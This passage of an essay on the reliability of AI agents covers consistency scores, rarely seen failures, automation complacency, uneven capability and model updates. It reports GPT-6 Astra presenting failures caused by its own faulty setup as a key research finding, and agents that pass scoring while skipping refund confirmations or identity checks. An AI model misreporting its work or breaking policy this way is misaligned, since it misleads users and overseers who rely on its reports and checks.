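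| Predictability | Asked each agent how confident it was after it finished | Recent models' confidence matched their success rates better, but on GAIA it was not noticeably better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of releases, it improved much less than accuracy did, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA.

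Part of this lag comes from the way Rabanser and colleagues score consistency. If an agent completes a task in a share *p* of its runs, the score is (2*p* − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always or never completes it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. The agents in the earlier table would score 0.64, 0.68 and 1 if researchers ran them often enough. So when better models start to solve a task that older models never solved, consistency on that task falls before it rises. Most models also scored close to the maximum on two of the three robustness tests, so they had little room to improve on those tests.

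The result still matters for trust, because a user can plan around a task that an agent never completes, but not around one that it completes half the time. Agents may also be less consistent in practice than in the study, because the researchers turned off a setting that makes a model's output vary where they could.

Benchmarks can also be a poor guide to how models do on other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports on a November test by the research group Epoch AI, which gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

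Someone who had seen only the benchmark results would have expected the two models to be equally useful to Epoch, but the quality of their work differed by 17 points. That gap doesn't show whether either model would do as well on a second attempt, and a reliable system also has to succeed on similar tasks and under changed conditions.

### Rare failures go unseen

Users learn where a system is weak by seeing it fail, so they have few chances to learn this about a fairly dependable system. If an agent fails in 2 percent of its runs, a user has a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no failures in 20 runs, even if they would notice every one. A perfect record over 20 runs is also weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because an agent that fails 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of achieving it.

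Whether this matters depends on what a failure costs. Suppose checking a result takes 5 minutes, and a failure that nobody catches costs 600 minutes to put right. If *r* is the agent's reliability, checking pays as long as

(1 − *r*) × 600 > 5

which is true until reliability passes 99.2 percent. With the agent that fails 2 percent of the time, an unchecked run costs an average of 12 minutes, so a 5-minute check is well worth it.

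Yet over 20 runs, two thirds of the people who skip the checks will save 100 minutes and lose nothing. The rest will lose at least ten hours, which makes skipping the checks a bad choice on average. To be 95 percent confident that an agent had passed the 99.2 percent threshold, a user would have to spend 30 hours checking about 360 runs and find no failures.

The calculation assumes that a check catches every failure. If a check catches only half of them, checking stops being worthwhile at 98.3 percent. The calculation also counts only the user's time, not harm to anyone else.

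Some failures don't show in the result. τ-bench's scoring program checks only the final database and what the agent told the customer, so an agent can break company policy by issuing a refund without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that skips an identity check when the caller happens to be the real account holder. The omission does no harm in that case, but the next caller could be a thief. To find such lapses, the researchers had a model read the whole conversation. A user who sees only the changed booking would count that run as a success, and might trust the agent more for being quick.

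### People watch steady machines less

People can also miss failures because they have stopped looking for them. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant system were much worse at catching its misses than people with a variable one.

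The experiment mainly compared machines whose reliability was constant with machines whose reliability varied, so it does not directly show that people watch a machine less when it is right 99 percent of the time than when it is right 90 percent of the time. The effect also depended on how busy people were. When they only had to monitor the system, they caught its misses very well whether or not its reliability varied. Their monitoring suffered when they had other tasks to do, and people usually hand a task to an agent so that they can do something else.

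*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that varied how much of a job a machine did. More automation improved people's results while the machine worked, but worsened them when it failed. The harm was most likely once the machine moved from giving people information to choosing what to do. AI agents routinely make such choices. This meta-analysis, too, concerned how much the machine did, not how often it was right.

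Anthropic's paid coding testers also refused fewer dangerous commands after a long run of harmless requests, though they may have been tired rather than more trusting.

Improving a machine can let more mistakes through if people then check its work much less carefully. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in 100 tasks and its user catches 8, so 2 get through. An improved version makes only 4 mistakes, but the user now pays less attention and catches 1, so 3 get through. If the improved version made only 2 mistakes, no more would get through than before, even if the user never checked.

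### Hard successes and easy mistakes

Nobody can test a system on every task, so people guess what it can do from what they have seen it do. Such guesses are often right about other people. A student who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions, so an employer has little reason to check. But a language model that solves the equations may still get the fractions wrong, or fail at some other task that looks easy to a person.

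In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people judging where else a model would succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong. The examples covered 79 tasks from two sets of benchmark questions. People's judgments were consistent enough for the researchers to predict, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

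A better model can leave people worse off if they rely on it in more places than they should. Suppose a right answer saves a minute and a wrong one wastes 20. People trust a weak model with only 100 easy questions, and it gets 98 right, so they gain 58 minutes. A stronger model answers some hard questions well, so people trust it with 1,000 questions of all kinds. It gets 940 right and 60 wrong, and they lose 260 minutes. This could happen even if the stronger model answered the 100 easy questions perfectly.

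In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported that models did better on questions people found easier, but could not be counted on to avoid mistakes at any level of difficulty. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who commented on the paper for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the larger models tended to give plausible wrong answers where others would have avoided the question. This makes it harder for users to learn a model's limits than if it had declined to answer.

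The paper's title is easy to misread, because larger models did better overall on difficult tasks. The tested models are also old now. The researchers later posted dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those also date from 2024, and chosen examples can't show how common such failures were.

Current models make fewer of these mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes using Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. The model turned a small keyboard with no public instructions into a games console and got the games working on its first try. It also rebuilt the poet W. H. Auden's famously hard 1941 literature course, and Mollick's checks found no major errors. But the first version of the course was a dull website full of tests, and the model did not detect the problem until Mollick complained. Mollick concludes that the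 model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

That is one experienced user's impression. Another case shows that a strong model can get something basic wrong. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98 percent on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics. But when Epoch had it run a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, and 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

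A person with that mathematical ability would probably have suspected the setup. A reader who knew about the FrontierMath score might also have believed the finding, since the report was competent and nothing was obviously missing. One case is weak evidence of how often GPT-6 Astra makes this kind of mistake, but people are least likely to look for this kind.

### Updates move the mistakes

A regular user may learn where a system fails and can then rely on it everywhere else. An update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), where people did 150 rounds of a task with advice from an AI. At the 75th round, the researchers replaced an AI that was 80 percent accurate with one that was 85 percent accurate.

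People and the new AI did better together than before, unless it made mistakes where the old AI had been right. In that case they did worse, even though the AI itself had improved. Their results later stabilized again.

Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right and its user has learned to handle the other 20 alone, so together they get all 100 right. An update then reduces the AI's mistakes to 15. If all 15 are among the old 20, the user's habits still work. But if all 15 are new, the user needlessly does 20 cases by hand and accepts 15 wrong answers, so their combined accuracy falls from 100 to 85 percent.

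The experiment used a simple AI whose weak points people could learn in 75 rounds. An update is less harmful to people who have never learned where a system fails. For people who have, harmful updates may be common, because in simulations of three high-stakes fields, training an AI on more data made it more accurate but could also introduce surprisingly many new mistakes.

Developers can reduce the damage by training an updated AI with a heavier penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the penalty to individual users and improved this trade-off on average, although the gain varied widely between users.

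An average score can't show whether an update has changed where a model makes mistakes. GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on Epoch's work tasks in October 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent in November. Even if the tasks were identical, the newer model could have avoided many of the older one's mistakes and made as many new ones. People who had learned which parts of GPT-6 Astra's work to check would then be checking the wrong parts.

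### Will greater capability close the gap?

These problems may not go away on their own as agents improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect system would have no rare failures for people to miss and no mistakes for an update to move, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep setting harder ones.

The reply also holds for imperfect systems, because a high average success rate leaves little room for inconsistency. If a model succeeds in 98 percent of single runs on average, its pass^8 is at least 85 percent, no matter how its failures are spread across tasks.

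Some results from 2026 support the reply. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task from its work tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step, so their trust seems to have followed the model's good record on the task.

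Fable also seems to have improved quickly on Epoch's harder work. Version 5.1 averaged 65 percent in October, and version 5.2 averaged 82 percent in November. If the two sets of tasks were comparable, a user's experience of version 5.1 would already be out of date.

But those scores are still far from reliable work. They give the share of requirements a model met, and Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch would have rejected or revised work that scored 65 percent if an employee had submitted it. Even the best coding agents often fail on some realistic jobs. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on tasks in real companies' private code, including changes to billing and taxes. Fable 5.1 had the top result in September, at 38.8 percent.

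Greater capability also encourages people to delegate longer tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. It will complete about 60 percent of 50-step tasks. A better agent that gets 99.8 percent of steps right will complete about 90 percent of them. But if people then give the better agent 250-step tasks, it will again complete only about 60 percent. This example exaggerates the problem, because real agents can often notice and correct a wrong step. Still, Claude Code users were setting more ambitious tasks as the product improved.

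So far, greater capability has closed the reliability gap on particular tasks once models routinely succeeded at them, as with Epoch's charts. The gap remains on tasks that models have only recently begun to manage, and these are the tasks likely to impress people. Someone who trusts the whole system equally will therefore trust it too little on some tasks and too much on others.

### What would help users

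Developers could publish success rates for each type of task. GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of τ-bench's retail runs but 35 percent of its airline runs, so a single figure for customer service would have misled both a shop and an airline. Models' rankings can also vary by field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch's index by field. GPT-6 Astra had the higher overall score, 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164.

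The evidence that accuracy figures for each task would improve people's trust is indirect. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, a stated accuracy figure influenced people most before they had seen how the model performed. Figures for each task would therefore probably help new users most, and new users know least about a system's weaknesses. But a figure that was wrong, or measured on easier tasks than their own, would mislead them.

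Where users see the information may also matter. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, showing people a pricing formula did harm, but a note about an apartment's unusual layout, placed next to the apartment it described, almost eliminated that harm. An agent could similarly warn a user at the start of a task that it often fails at that kind of work.

Repeated runs of the same task would show how far a user can count on a success. Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and software on ten tasks and scored 640 runs, or eight runs per task for each combination. Fable 5.1's 38.8 percent is therefore 31 successes out of 80. It might have solved three of the ten tasks in all eight runs, or it might have failed at least once on every task. A company deciding what to delegate would want to know which.

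Eight runs are still too few to prove high reliability, since an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on a task has a 43 percent chance of succeeding in all eight. They are more useful for exposing poor reliability, because an agent that fails three of the eight clearly needs checking. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend rewording the instructions between runs and repeating the tests over time, because the tools and data an agent depends on change. A company could keep a set of its own tasks and rerun them after every update to see whether the agent now makes mistakes in different places.

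How much checking is worthwhile depends on the stakes. With a check that takes 5 minutes and catches every failure, the thresholds are:

| Cost of a missed failure | Checking pays until reliability passes |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 91.7% |
| 10 hours | 99.2% |
| 100 hours | 99.92% |

The same agent may therefore need no checking when it sorts notes but need checking every time it changes a payroll. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish agents whose work a person reviews before it takes effect from those that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. Aviation regulators are much stricter, aiming for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

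Asking people to check more may not be enough. Wout Schellaert, who worked on the Nature paper, argues in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision is not the solution, because people rely on models too much and can't recognize the models' errors. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands supports this, since an automatic check stopped far more of them than people did. But the test included only plainly dangerous commands, and an automatic check might do much worse at recognizing a misleading research finding or a dull website.

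People could save effort by checking only the runs an agent is least confident about, but this works only if the agent is less confident when it fails. Good calibration on average does not guarantee that. Rabanser and colleagues found that on GAIA's open-ended tasks, recent models were not noticeably better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, and some were worse. For such tasks, it is safer to choose which runs to check by how much harm a mistake would do than by the agent's confidence.
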